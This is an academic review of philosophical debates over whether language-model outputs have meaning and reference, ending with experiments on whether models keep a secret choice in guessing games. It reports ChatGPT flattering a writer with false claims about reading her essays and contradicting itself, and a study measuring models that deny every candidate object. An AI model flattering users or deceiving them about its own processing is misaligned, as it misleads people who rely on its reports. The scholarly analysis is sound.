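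Their own account starts with what makes a sound or a string of letters one word rather than another. Form alone doesn't determine this, since "capital" and "Capitol" sound the same, and a wave that leaves the letters of "Spain" in the sand has not written a word. The philosopher David Kaplan held that the speaker's intention determines it, so someone who says "racket" has used the word for a noise if that is the word she intended to use.

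Stone and Stojnić argue against this from slips of the tongue. In the psychological models they rely on, a speaker first forms a message and picks out a concept to put into words. The concept activates an entry in her mental lexicon, or store of words, and some of the activation spreads to related entries. The concept of a dog activates "dog", but also "cat", "bark" and "bone" to some degree. Only the most active entry goes on to the later stages, which fit the word into the grammar of the sentence and work out its sounds. This is usually the right entry, but sometimes a related one is more active, and a speaker who wanted to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". She has produced the word "bat" without intending to. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the entry the production process selects determines which word the speaker has produced.

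Other slips happen after selection. A speaker who says "fig beet" for "big feet" has selected the right entries and then swapped their first sounds. On this account, she has still produced the words "big" and "feet" but pronounced them badly.

An entry's history determines which word it belongs to. "Racket" in the tennis sense goes back through French names of games to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand. "Racket" meaning a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. A speaker's entry for either word is connected to that word's origin through the people she learned it from, the people they learned it from, and so on.

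Stone and Stojnić argue that language models select words in a way similar enough to how people do. Training gives a model different contextual vectors for the two words spelled "racket", because one tends to occur near "tennis" and "serve" and the other near "din" and "banging". English speakers wrote the training text, so these vectors are also connected to the words' origins. A model has to recover words from tokens that often don't match them, but listeners face a similar task, since "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound identical.

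This appeal to history suggests an answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about English*. Even if a model trained on that imagined language had the same weights as one trained on English, its words would have different histories. On Stone and Stojnić's account, they would therefore have different meanings. The history of the word "bat" would connect a chatbot's output with bats, even if nothing inside the model could by itself.

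In another respect the two accounts are closer than they seem, since a selected entry, like the representation behind an implicit intention, is an internal state that leads to behaviour. But they differ when a speaker makes a slip and says "tennis bat". She is thinking of a racket but has selected the entry "bat", and for Stone and Stojnić only the entry matters. A chatbot could therefore produce a particular word without having a thought that the word expresses.

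### From words to conventional meanings

Stone and Stojnić hold that once a speaker has produced a word, it automatically has its conventional meaning. So a quiz contestant who says "rats" instead of "cats" has said something false and loses the point. People can still use an old form in a new way, such as by naming a pet aardvark Napoleon, but Stone and Stojnić say that the owner has then coined a second word with the same spelling as the emperor's name. They point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" cannot be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second.

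One objection is that conventions hold among people who intend to coordinate with one another, and a chatbot may have no such intentions. Stone and Stojnić reply that a chatbot need only conform to the conventions. They compare it to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although it does not intentionally follow the rules.

The comparison works well for sentences with one reading but less well for ambiguous ones, because chess players have a rule for avoiding ambiguity. If either of two knights could have moved to a square, the player has to write down which one did. English has no such rule, so a chatbot can follow every convention of the language and still output a sentence with two readings.

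### Phil, Stanley and Liz

Pronouns look like a harder case for Stone and Stojnić, since the dictionary meaning of "she" does not determine whom a sentence is about. They propose that a conversation has a running record, which each new word updates according to the rules of the language. The record includes a ranking of the people and things under discussion by prominence. A pronoun refers to the highest-ranked one that fits it, so "she" refers to the most prominent female, even if the speaker has someone else in mind.

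The connections between sentences, which linguists call coherence relations, affect this ranking. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there" is easy to follow because the second sentence explains the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach", readers look for an explanation and don't find one.

In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the coherence relation between the clauses determines whom Liz poked. If the second clause describes a result of the first, Liz poked Phil because he had tickled Stanley. If the sentence draws a parallel between two things that happened to Stanley, she poked Stanley. According to Stone and Stojnić, the result relation makes "him" refer to the subject of the first clause, while the parallel relation makes it refer to the object, which has the same grammatical position as "him".

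Stone and Stojnić argue that these relations are more than clues to what the speaker intended. They cite an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Kehler reports that people find this sentence defective, as if the speaker had used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. Yet Thatcher is the only woman in it, so readers looking for the speaker's intention should settle on her easily. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a rule of English governs the parallel relation and makes "her" refer to Reagan, even though the result is nonsense.

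The argument depends on that judgment, and some readers may easily take "her" to be Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić also note that the sentence is acceptable if the speaker stresses "her". This matters for chatbots because their written answers usually don't mark stress, so two utterances that listeners could easily tell apart would look the same.

### Producing words without asserting anything

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, the philosopher Mitchell Green also argues that chatbots' words have their usual meaning, but he assumes less about how people produce speech. He starts from J. L. Austin's distinction between phatic, locutionary and illocutionary acts. A speaker performs a phatic act when she utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. She performs a locutionary act if she also understands the words, and an illocutionary act if she commits herself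 to what they express, for instance by asserting it.

Suppose someone utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, but not what either means. He has performed a phatic act. The sentence means that the dog barks, so if the dog does bark, the speaker has said something true without knowing what he said. Green says that if dust happened to settle in the shape of the same letters, there would be no words there, because the grammar of Swahili had no influence on where the dust fell.

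Green argues that language models perform at least phatic acts, since there is strong evidence that they are sensitive to grammar. He takes no position on whether they can assert anything or understand language. He thinks Bender and her colleagues were wrong to infer from a model's lack of communicative intent that its text has no meaning, because a phatic act doesn't require such intent.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could question whether models perform phatic acts. Austin's definition, which Green quotes, requires a speaker to utter words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary. This might mean the speaker has to treat them as words of a language, as the person in the Swahili example does. Green's own condition, sensitivity to grammar, is easier for a machine to meet.

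Green accepts that some chatbot sentences may have no single interpretation. If a model's training text often uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, the name will be ambiguous in the model's output. A sentence that mentions the four causes is probably about the philosopher, and one that mentions Jackie Onassis is probably about the magnate. In other cases, Green says, there may be no fact about which man is meant. He doesn't consider this an objection to his view, because people are also sometimes ambiguous without realising it.

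Green also thinks that a chatbot's users can supply some of the meaning its sentences leave open. "The metal is not warm enough" makes a different claim depending on whether someone wants to keep a plate of food warm or to work iron. He is reluctant to say that a chatbot has either purpose, but a user who asks about the metal will usually have one. This helps less with the briefcase summary, because a user who only wants to know what the report says has no purpose that favours one reading over the other.

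Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains why a chatbot's words could have meaning even if it has no thoughts. Philosophers have separate theories of how mental states and words come to be about things. Grindrod finds it implausible that language models meet the conditions for mental states, but he argues that their output can still be meaningful because the meaning of words, unlike that of thoughts, can depend on a language that already exists. He concludes that models use words meaningfully according to two theories of linguistic meaning, Gareth Evans's account of naming practices and Ruth Millikan's account of meaning in terms of function.

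If Grindrod is right, words could still get their meaning from a speaker's intention in some cases and from an established language in others. This makes it easier to accept that the summary about Frank is a meaningful English sentence. But established English supports both readings of the summary equally, so Grindrod's argument does not by itself favour either.

### Why true answers can still mislead

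Stone and Stojnić require little for an answer to be meaningful, and they stress that a meaningful answer need not be true, useful or trustworthy. They think that a chatbot's extravagant flattery would be wrong even if some future chatbot really did read essays as an editor does and found Guinzburg's work stunning, because flattery leads people to overestimate a chatbot and use it compulsively. Fact-checkers would be unlikely to object to "stunning", since by their standards it is an opinion that evidence can neither confirm nor refute.

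Some of ChatGPT's other replies contained no obvious falsehood. Before the conversation went wrong, it offered to write a paragraph for the letter to the agent, although she had not asked for help with writing. Stone and Stojnić compare such offers to website features designed to keep people using the site. They also cite ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple pattern-matching to turn users' statements into questions. Its users felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener, and Stone and Stojnić think ChatGPT's claims about reading like an editor encourage the same kind of mistake.

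They doubt that theories of intention will help developers with any of this. If pronouns required intentions that chatbots lack, a developer might replace every pronoun with the phrase it stands for. ChatGPT would then have written "because I never saw specific references like Madonna or Instagram" instead of "because I never saw them", making its apology longer but no better.

Stone and Stojnić are right about the apology, because everyone knew what "them" referred to. But replacing "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" with "Frank hit a boy who was carrying a briefcase" would be a real improvement, regardless of the chatbot's intentions, because the first sentence could leave a user falsely believing that Frank used the briefcase to hit the boy.

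### What selects one structure

Stone and Stojnić's rules determine whom Liz poked only once something has settled whether the sentence describes a result or draws a parallel. Stone and Stojnić say that the sentence has two logical forms, each of which gives "him" one definite referent. They do not say what makes a particular printed sentence have one form rather than the other.

For human speakers, they could extend their account from words to sentences. The process that produced the sentence gave it one structure, just as it selected one of the words spelled "racket", and the speaker need not have intended either. The clerk's summary would then have whichever structure that process gave it. If he understood the report, he presumably grouped "the boy with the briefcase" as one phrase, so what he wrote was true.

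To give the same answer about a chatbot, Stone and Stojnić would have to find something in the model that makes the selection. Older programs follow their designers' decisions about what to express, but a language model contains no record of such a choice. Even for single words, they admit that working out which item a model has selected is "not a straightforward analysis".

Researchers could still look for evidence by comparing the model's state at "with" in the summary to its state at "with" in sentences that have only one sensible structure, such as "Frank hit the nail with the hammer" and "Frank hit the boy with the freckles". If the state resembled one of these more than the other, and changing it also changed what the model wrote next about the briefcase, it would be reasonable to say that the model had selected a structure. The word "with" might make the difference easier to detect,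 since it means roughly "using" on one reading and "having" on the other.

As with "bat", the timing of the state would matter. If the state appears only after "briefcase", it may show how the model interpreted the words it had already produced, rather than why it produced them.

For "Liz poked him", researchers could let a model continue from the same point many times. If it nearly always described Phil's reaction to the poke, that would suggest it had built the result structure. If Phil reacted in about half of the continuations and Stanley in the other half, the model probably had not settled on either one when it produced "him". Asking the chatbot whom it meant would be much less informative, because its answers can contradict each other. In the conversation about the essays, ChatGPT first wrote that the references to Madonna and Instagram had stuck with it, and later that it had never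 seen them.

The need to examine the model fits badly with another of Stone and Stojnić's claims. They imagine three chatbots that produce the same dialogue. Human workers write the first chatbot's replies, a simple program stitches together the second's from existing passages, and a neural network computes the third's. Stone and Stojnić hold that the replies have the same meaning in all three cases, and that developers should appraise them the same way whatever the mechanism. This seems right for the sentence "I am actually reading them".

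The view that the production process determines a sentence's structure seems wrong for the summary about Frank. A human worker who wrote the summary would have built one structure. The simple program might have copied "the boy with the briefcase" from a passage where those words described the boy. The network might have built either structure, or neither. On this view, the same printed summary could be true when one chatbot outputs it and false when another does. Stone and Stojnić could accept this, but then developers would have to know about the mechanism to judge whether an ambiguous answer was correct.

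If nothing in the model selects a structure, the best conclusion is that there is no fact about which claim the sentence makes, although it is still a meaningful English sentence. Green draws the same kind of conclusion about "Aristotle". If a textbook printed the sentence to illustrate ambiguity, it would also have both readings without being used to make either claim. This would be a limited exception to Stone and Stojnić's view that a chatbot's sentence, in its context, expresses a definite claim.

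On Stone and Stojnić's account, whether the summary is true depends on how the model produced it. If the model put "the boy with the briefcase" together as one phrase, the summary is true, even if the model intended nothing by it. If the model attached "with the briefcase" to "hit", the summary is false, even if the model represented the report correctly, just as the quiz contestant who says "rats" loses the point despite knowing about cats. If the model selected neither structure, the summary is meaningful but neither true nor false about how the briefcase was involved.

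## Peano, Marion Starlight and how a model's names refer

People often use names without knowing much about the people who bear them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student called Luke who has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and texts the claim to a friend. The claim is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

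Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke would have said something true about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen think he has clearly said something false about Peano. Their explanation is that Luke got the name from a writer who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano.

This explanation belongs to semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Externalists say the same about many common nouns. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if he calls an elm a beech, because his word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

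Suppose developers train a language model on the sentence Luke read, and the model outputs that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. A sceptic may object that the model has only received strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people had already used those strings to refer to things, and that a word's history can determine its reference even if its user has no access to that history. They conclude that if the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, the name refers to him when the model uses it. They think chatbots look more like Luke than like ants making patterns in sand, but they don't claim to have settled whether chatbots belong to such a community.

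They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that he could also send a message about Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. But Izzy wants things, so his case doesn't show that a system without desires or intentions could refer to Peano too.

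### What keeps a borrowed name attached

Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that someone who hears a name borrows its reference only if he intends to use the name for the same person the speaker used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use Kripke's condition against Mandelkern and Linzen. They accept that a student like Luke need not think about deferring to anyone. They say he defers implicitly, because the concept of Peano he acquired from the article explains his use of the name. If he later called an aardvark Peano, he would need a second concept to explain that use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have such concepts. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have an implicit intention to follow its community's usage. But they warn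 against asking more of models than of children, who refer to things successfully without any clear idea of a linguistic community.

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* tries to explain how a language model's names can refer without appealing to the model's intentions. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states at all, and he separates learning a name from using it later. People use familiar names more or less automatically, so he thinks a later use keeps its reference as long as the speaker doesn't intend to depart from earlier usage, which a model without intentions never does. When someone first learns a name, however, something must ensure that she will use it as others have. Koch argues that this is an intention in people and the design in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts use them. Kripke wanted to exclude speakers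 who deliberately give a name a new bearer, and Koch says that developers have built language models so that this cannot happen.

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler rejects this description of training. He says the texts supply only data about the probabilities of word sequences. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer without it mattering that the books express philosophical claims. Wheeler also cites ChatGPT's account of how it works. This adds little, since another of its replies to him described such accounts as summaries of public documents, produced without any view of its internal states.

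The comparison with counting "and" is also misleading. How often a philosopher writes "and" depends very little on his subject, whereas the words around "Peano" depend heavily on what people have written about Peano. So a model's use of the name could depend on the man himself through a long series of causes.

Koch's claim about the design is still too strong. Training rewards a model for continuing many kinds of text, including stories in which someone gives an old name to a new pet. After a paragraph about an aardvark called Napoleon, a well-trained model will keep using "Napoleon" for the aardvark. Its design therefore makes it follow the use that the preceding text supports, even when that isn't the established use. This is usually what a reader would want, but it doesn't determine what a name refers to when the preceding text supports two uses equally.

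### The many people called Muhammad

Gareth Evans proposed a different causal theory, which Koch also discusses. Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it, the thing most of that information comes from. The information may be false, and the reference can change as new information comes from something else.

In 2021 Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapted this idea to AI systems. Under the principle Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote from them, a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Reference then requires neither an intention to defer nor any other attitude.

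Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has "just one vector encoding of the name". That vector may have no dominant source, or its dominant source may be a famous boxer. If it is the boxer, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

Contextual vectors weaken this objection, because a model can process the name differently in a passage about boxing and a passage about banking. But they do not remove it, because the bank's customer may not appear in the training data, and Cappelen and Dever's principle, as quoted, covers only information from training. Koch handles the customer's case better by suggesting that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message and inherit its reference, though only for that conversation. If the customer gives his name and asks for his score, his message connects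 "Muhammad" with him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper worry about any purely causal account is that most effects do not represent their causes. Articles about the boxer might be the main cause of a vector's values without the vector being about him. To answer this, an externalist needs to say what else makes the vector a representation. A plausible answer would include how the model uses the vector to produce claims about the boxer.

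### Photocopies and new sentences

Even if each word in an answer refers to something, the whole answer may be new. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask how a new sentence could have meaning if language models are only tools for passing on what people have written. They call this view bibliotechnism and develop it from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses.

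A photocopy has derived meaning, which it inherits from the original even if nobody intended to make the copy. If a page of a biography of Shakespeare came loose and blew into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" would still refer to the poet on every copy the machine made.

Lederman and Mahowald then consider simple programs that produce new text. One program copies single words at random from human writing. By luck it might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would have its usual meaning, but they think the string as a whole would mean nothing, because only chance connected the words. A second program takes a sentence a person wrote and replaces the name in it with another, so it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". They count this sentence as false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

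A language model does not keep to the structure of any one original text, so it must preserve something more general. Grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that models preserve intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the words in an answer get their meanings from human writing, and the model's sensitivity to intelligibility leads it to combine them into sentences that make sense.

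Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a dilemma about what it takes to understand a text. If a reader only has to interpret it by the conventions of some language, then almost any string is intelligible, because some possible language gives it a meaning, and chatbot text has only ersatz meaning. If the reader must instead arrive at the producer's interpretation, then nobody can understand a chatbot's text, because the chatbot had no interpretation.

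The dilemma overlooks part of Lederman and Mahowald's proposal. For a string to have a meaning, they require not only that somebody could understand it, but also that its words come from meaningful writing and that the model combine them in a way that depends on the intelligibility of that writing. Words that the wind makes in sand meet only the first condition. Someone can accept the other two without supposing that the model interprets anything.

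Their account helps much less with ambiguous sentences. A photocopy of an ambiguous note keeps the meaning its author intended, but a new sentence from a language model has no single author whose intention could settle its meaning. If both readings are intelligible, sensitivity to intelligibility does not favour either.

### What the designers intended

Wheeler agrees that chatbot text depends on human writing for its meaning, but he thinks the designers' intentions are the ones that matter. His main example comes from his own email. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an account. Bank of America sends them messages that begin "Message for SAMUEL", and each message is about one of them in particular, although no employee was thinking of either. Wheeler meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank's computer then generated the messages. He attributes the reference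 to an intention that the bank and its customers share.

Wheeler compares ChatGPT to a thermostat whose display reads "The temperature is 70.3 F." The thermostat intends nothing, but its display can be true or false because somebody designed it to display truths. In his view, ChatGPT's sentences can also be true or false because its developers designed it to give true and relevant answers. If an identical system came into existence by accident, its output would be neither true nor false.

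Lederman and Mahowald had already considered an explanation of this sort. Suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to run a chatbot. They argue that it would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. Wheeler might accept that consequence, since he accepts that an accidental copy of ChatGPT would not produce truths.

The bank's computer also holds a record connecting each message with the Samuel who filled in the form, which chatbots usually lack for the names they write. Stone and Stojnić point out that when ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" about Amanda Guinzburg's essays, no designer had decided that such a phrase was needed or what it should refer to. A general intention to build a truthful chatbot may explain why its answers can be true or false, but it doesn't supply a record of whom a particular name refers to.

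### An invented name

Every explanation so far depends on an earlier use of the name or on a record of its bearer. Lederman and Mahowald therefore asked GPT-4 for a name with no history. Their prompt told it to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and use the made-up name to state true facts about them without revealing who they were.

GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century and wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy. Starlight played a critical role in the French Revolution, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. They did not check the training data, but probably nobody in it had used the name for him. If so, the reference could not have come from there.

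They describe a second task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and then uses those names to describe it. The parts would not have existed before the model drew them. They expected models to succeed but left systematic tests to others.

A supporter of bibliotechnism could suggest that the user supplied the missing intention, by intending "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever best fitted the description. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a program might have generated the same prompt by chance, and the name in the answer would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They find it more promising to appeal to how readers understand the answer. But readers would understand the same words just as well if the wind had written them in sand, and then the words would mean nothing. A defender of this approach would have to explain why the model's words have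 meaning when the wind's would not, without mentioning attitudes in whatever produced the text.

Lederman and Mahowald think a simpler explanation is that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would account for the clues it gave and predict how it would answer further questions about Starlight.

However, the clues do not identify Robespierre so firmly, because Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also served on the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined with him. Robespierre is the natural guess because he is the most famous of the three. A person who had set the puzzle could say which of them he had chosen. But the dispute is over whether GPT-4 had chosen one, so the guess cannot prove that it had.

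Stone and Stojnić's account of meaning suggests how the name "Marion Starlight" might refer without an intention. They hold that people coin words through conventional moves in a conversation, which their capacity for language carries out automatically. Dr. X's instruction to the nurse concerned the patient in the room he pointed at, although he was thinking of someone else. Similarly, suppose a friend plays the same game with Paul Barras in mind, but confuses him with Robespierre, whom Barras helped to overthrow and outlived by decades. If the friend gives GPT-4's clues, the name might refer to the man they describe rather than to Barras. If public clues can fix the reference against a speaker's intention, they could also fix it for a model that has no intention.

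Many players would disagree about the friend, saying that the answer was Barras and the clues were wrong, much as Luke's text is about Peano although what it says is true of Gödel. But this helps Lederman and Mahowald only if GPT-4 also had someone in mind independently of the clues, and its answer alone is poor evidence of that.

### Explaining behaviour by intentions

Lederman and Mahowald base their argument on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must be reasonably simple and must predict what the system would do in many other circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, since gravity is just as simple and predicts more. But a woman's desire for coffee is a good explanation of why she buys some, because an explanation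 in terms of her cells would be far more complicated and hardly more accurate.

They do not claim to have proved interpretationism. They argue that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that language models have intentions after seeing cases like Marion Starlight. How much more depends on how much credence they give it. Write *c* for a person's confidence in interpretationism, *p* for the probability that models have intentions if it is true, and *q* for that probability if it is false. Her overall confidence that models have intentions is

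*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*.

Suppose *c* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, and the game raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 without changing *c* or *q*. Her confidence rises only from 0.14 to 0.2. For someone who thought interpretationism 80 per cent likely, it would rise from 0.26 to 0.5.

The desire is the hardest part of the explanation to justify. A person who sets a guessing game usually wants something from it, such as to amuse a friend, and may stop when she gets bored. GPT-4, by contrast, would have described a volcano if the prompt had asked for one. The explanation "it does what the prompt asks" predicts the same answer as a desire that the user believe something about Robespierre, so it is unclear what attributing that desire adds. An interpretationist can reply that a general desire to do as the user asks is still a desire, and that it produces particular intentions, as an employee's willingness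 to follow instructions does. The reply is reasonable, but it supports an intention to use a name in a certain way better than it supports a communicative intention, which must aim at what the reader will recognise and believe.

Cappelen and Dever go much further in a book that Stone and Stojnić quote. Their Whole Hog Thesis is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", which can make assertions, know things and want things. Their earlier principle about causal sources did not require an agent. They start from the fact that users routinely treat ChatGPT as believing things and trying to answer. They think these attributions work so well that philosophers should be slow to reject them.

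Guinzburg's conversation is strong evidence against relying on them, because treating ChatGPT as a reader with opinions misled her. A defender of the thesis could say that people lie too, and that her mistake was to trust a dishonest agent, but that would need evidence that ChatGPT had a stable aim in deceiving her. Its contradictory replies fit equally well with a system that produces, at each point in the conversation, whatever reply suits that point.

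### When a name fits two people

Suppose a user pastes in a long email thread about a budget. Two of the people writing are called Muhammad, one in finance and the other in marketing. The user asks who approved the budget, and the chatbot outputs "Muhammad approved it." In fact, the Muhammad in finance did.

The name's history in the thread connects it to both men. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a model's words may often refer indeterminately, since its training data come from many communities. They think human words do too, but to a lesser extent. On their view or Koch's, the name would refer to the man in finance if the model's answer depended on emails that used it for him. If the answer depended equally on emails about both men, there might be no fact about which man it was about. The same holds for derived meaning, because a copied name refers to whoever the original referred to.

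Extending Cappelen and Dever's causal principle to the thread would give a worse result. If the man in marketing had written most of the emails, he would be the dominant source of information about "Muhammad", and that alone would make the answer false.

The developers' goal of making the chatbot give true answers is a weak reason for Wheeler to say that the name refers to the man in finance, because it would make the answer true even if the model had confused the two men. He would do better to look for something in the system that serves the same purpose as the bank's record. His exchange with ChatGPT about the name "Tom Jones" shows a more practical solution. According to its output, ChatGPT ranks the possible bearers of a name by fame and context, and often asks which one the user means if real doubt remains. In the budget case, a chatbot could avoid the problem by giving a surname.

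For an interpretationist, the answer is about whichever man the model's other behaviour shows it meant. If the model went on to output that he worked in finance, and would do so however the user phrased the next question, that would be a good reason to say it meant the man in finance. If the department changed from one attempt to the next, saying that the model meant either man would explain very little. Cappelen and Dever can ask the chatbot which man it meant, as they would ask a person, but its reply could be made up.

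In the summary "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", the name refers to the Frank in the user's report on any of the externalist views. But the history of the words does not settle how the briefcase was involved, because "with" has long been used both for what someone has and for what someone uses. Derived meaning would settle it only if the model had carried over the report's connection between the briefcase and the boy, and the designers' wish for accurate summaries doesn't show that it did. Interpretationism can settle it. If the model would consistently go on to describe the briefcase as the boy's and deny that Frank used it as a weapon, then it meant the true reading, and the summary was true but badly worded.

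## Twenty questions and whether the model has an answer in mind

An interpretationist judges what a model meant partly by what it would go on to output. This works only if something keeps later output consistent with earlier output. Guessing games are a simple way to check this, because a player who answers questions about a secret object is supposed to choose the object first and stick to it.

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot such as ChatGPT does not choose an object when a user asks it to think of one, but produces each answer when the question arrives and keeps it consistent with its earlier answers. Many objects may still fit at any point in the game, and each new answer rules some of them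 out.

Their argument relies on the button that lets a user replace a chatbot's latest reply with a new one. Suppose the user gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot outputs "a teapot". The user presses the button, and the chatbot now outputs "a candle", which fits all the earlier answers equally well. If the chatbot had chosen the teapot at the start, the second reply would be hard to explain.

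This is a good argument because regenerating a reply changes only the random draws in that reply. The text of the game stays the same, so the model computes essentially the same vectors for everything up to the request to reveal the object. If those vectors had contained a definite choice that controlled the reply, both replies should have named the same object. However, a chatbot that names a teapot every time has not necessarily chosen it in advance, because a teapot may just be the most likely thing for it to name after that series of answers.

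Shanahan and colleagues described the models of 2023 and did not report how often the object changed. They also pointed out that the problem would be easy to fix, since a chatbot could record its object in an internal monologue hidden from the user or write it in code in the visible conversation. Many later models do write hidden reasoning, so the claim needs new tests before anyone applies it to them.

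Tufino's *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the argument into a classroom activity in which physics students can go back to any question and have the model answer it again. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash had said its object was man-made. When the user repeatedly asked whether the object was relatively small, the model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. The game ended with a lamp when continued from a "yes" and a car when continued from a "no".

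The mixture of answers proves little by itself, since "relatively small" is vague and someone thinking of a lamp might hesitate too. The later answers are better evidence, because a player with a lamp in mind might call it large but would not then say that it transports people and has four wheels. Tufino compares the model's play to a version of the game that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described, in which nobody chooses an object in advance and the answers gradually produce one. People can play that version successfully, so consistent answers do not show that the player had an object in mind.

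### Adding up the answers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a simpler game. Each conversation contained a request to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, followed by an acknowledgement that the model had done so. The researchers then asked about a single number, for example "Is the number you're thinking of 4?", and repeated this 200 times for each of the ten numbers.

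An honest player who has chosen a number would say yes to exactly one of the ten possible questions. The player might choose different numbers in different conversations, but the probabilities of a yes must still add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models. These models said no to almost every number, although each had supposedly chosen one. Models that write out reasoning did not reliably do better. The total was 0.03 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1.

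A few totals were close to 1, including 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But a program that chose no number and answered yes to each question with a probability of one in ten would also have a total of 1. GPT-4o's total also changed with the range of numbers, from 2.18 when the highest number was 3 to 0.08 when it was 20. A player with a number in mind would have a total of 1 in both games.

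The test assumes that players are honest. A model that chose a number but always denied it would score 0, the same as a model that chose nothing.

### Two tests from March 2026

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's choice persists during a game. They gave the model a list of ten numbers or other items and told it to choose one secretly. A second model asked yes-or-no questions to identify the choice. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, for the chosen item's position in the list. The main game continued without this question, so the model's report could not influence later answers.

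Their main measure, the drift rate, is the number of times the reported item changed divided by the number of turns. These are the average drift rates, in per cent:

| Model | Numbers | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 23 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 11 |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12 |
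| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71 | 33 |

In nearly every game, the item the model reported changed at least once. Random sampling cannot explain most of these changes, because the researchers turned off randomness in the answering model wherever the software allowed it. Reasoning sometimes reduced the changes and sometimes increased them. GPT-4o is the clearest case of what Shanahan and colleagues described. The item it reported changed in every game, even though a separate model found no contradictions in its answers.

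Luo and colleagues call the reported item the model's "internal belief state", but they observed only its replies and the probabilities of its next tokens. A model might have a stable choice that the question about list positions does not reveal, and they acknowledge that the numbering is artificial. The figure of 100 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes this worry more serious, because even a player who picked a new number at random each turn would occasionally pick the same one twice. Something about the question may therefore have caused the changes.

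They also trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to keep its reports close to its first one. Its reports became more stable, with the drift rate falling from 37 to 14 per cent, but the checking model still found contradictions among its answers in every game.

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) required the model to output its selected object, its reasoning and a yes-or-no answer on every turn. The objects came from short lists, such as apple, banana, orange and pear. After some opening questions that did not distinguish between the objects, the researchers made one copy of the conversation for each object still possible. In each copy, they asked whether that object was the selected one. If the model answered no in every copy, they counted the game as deceptive.

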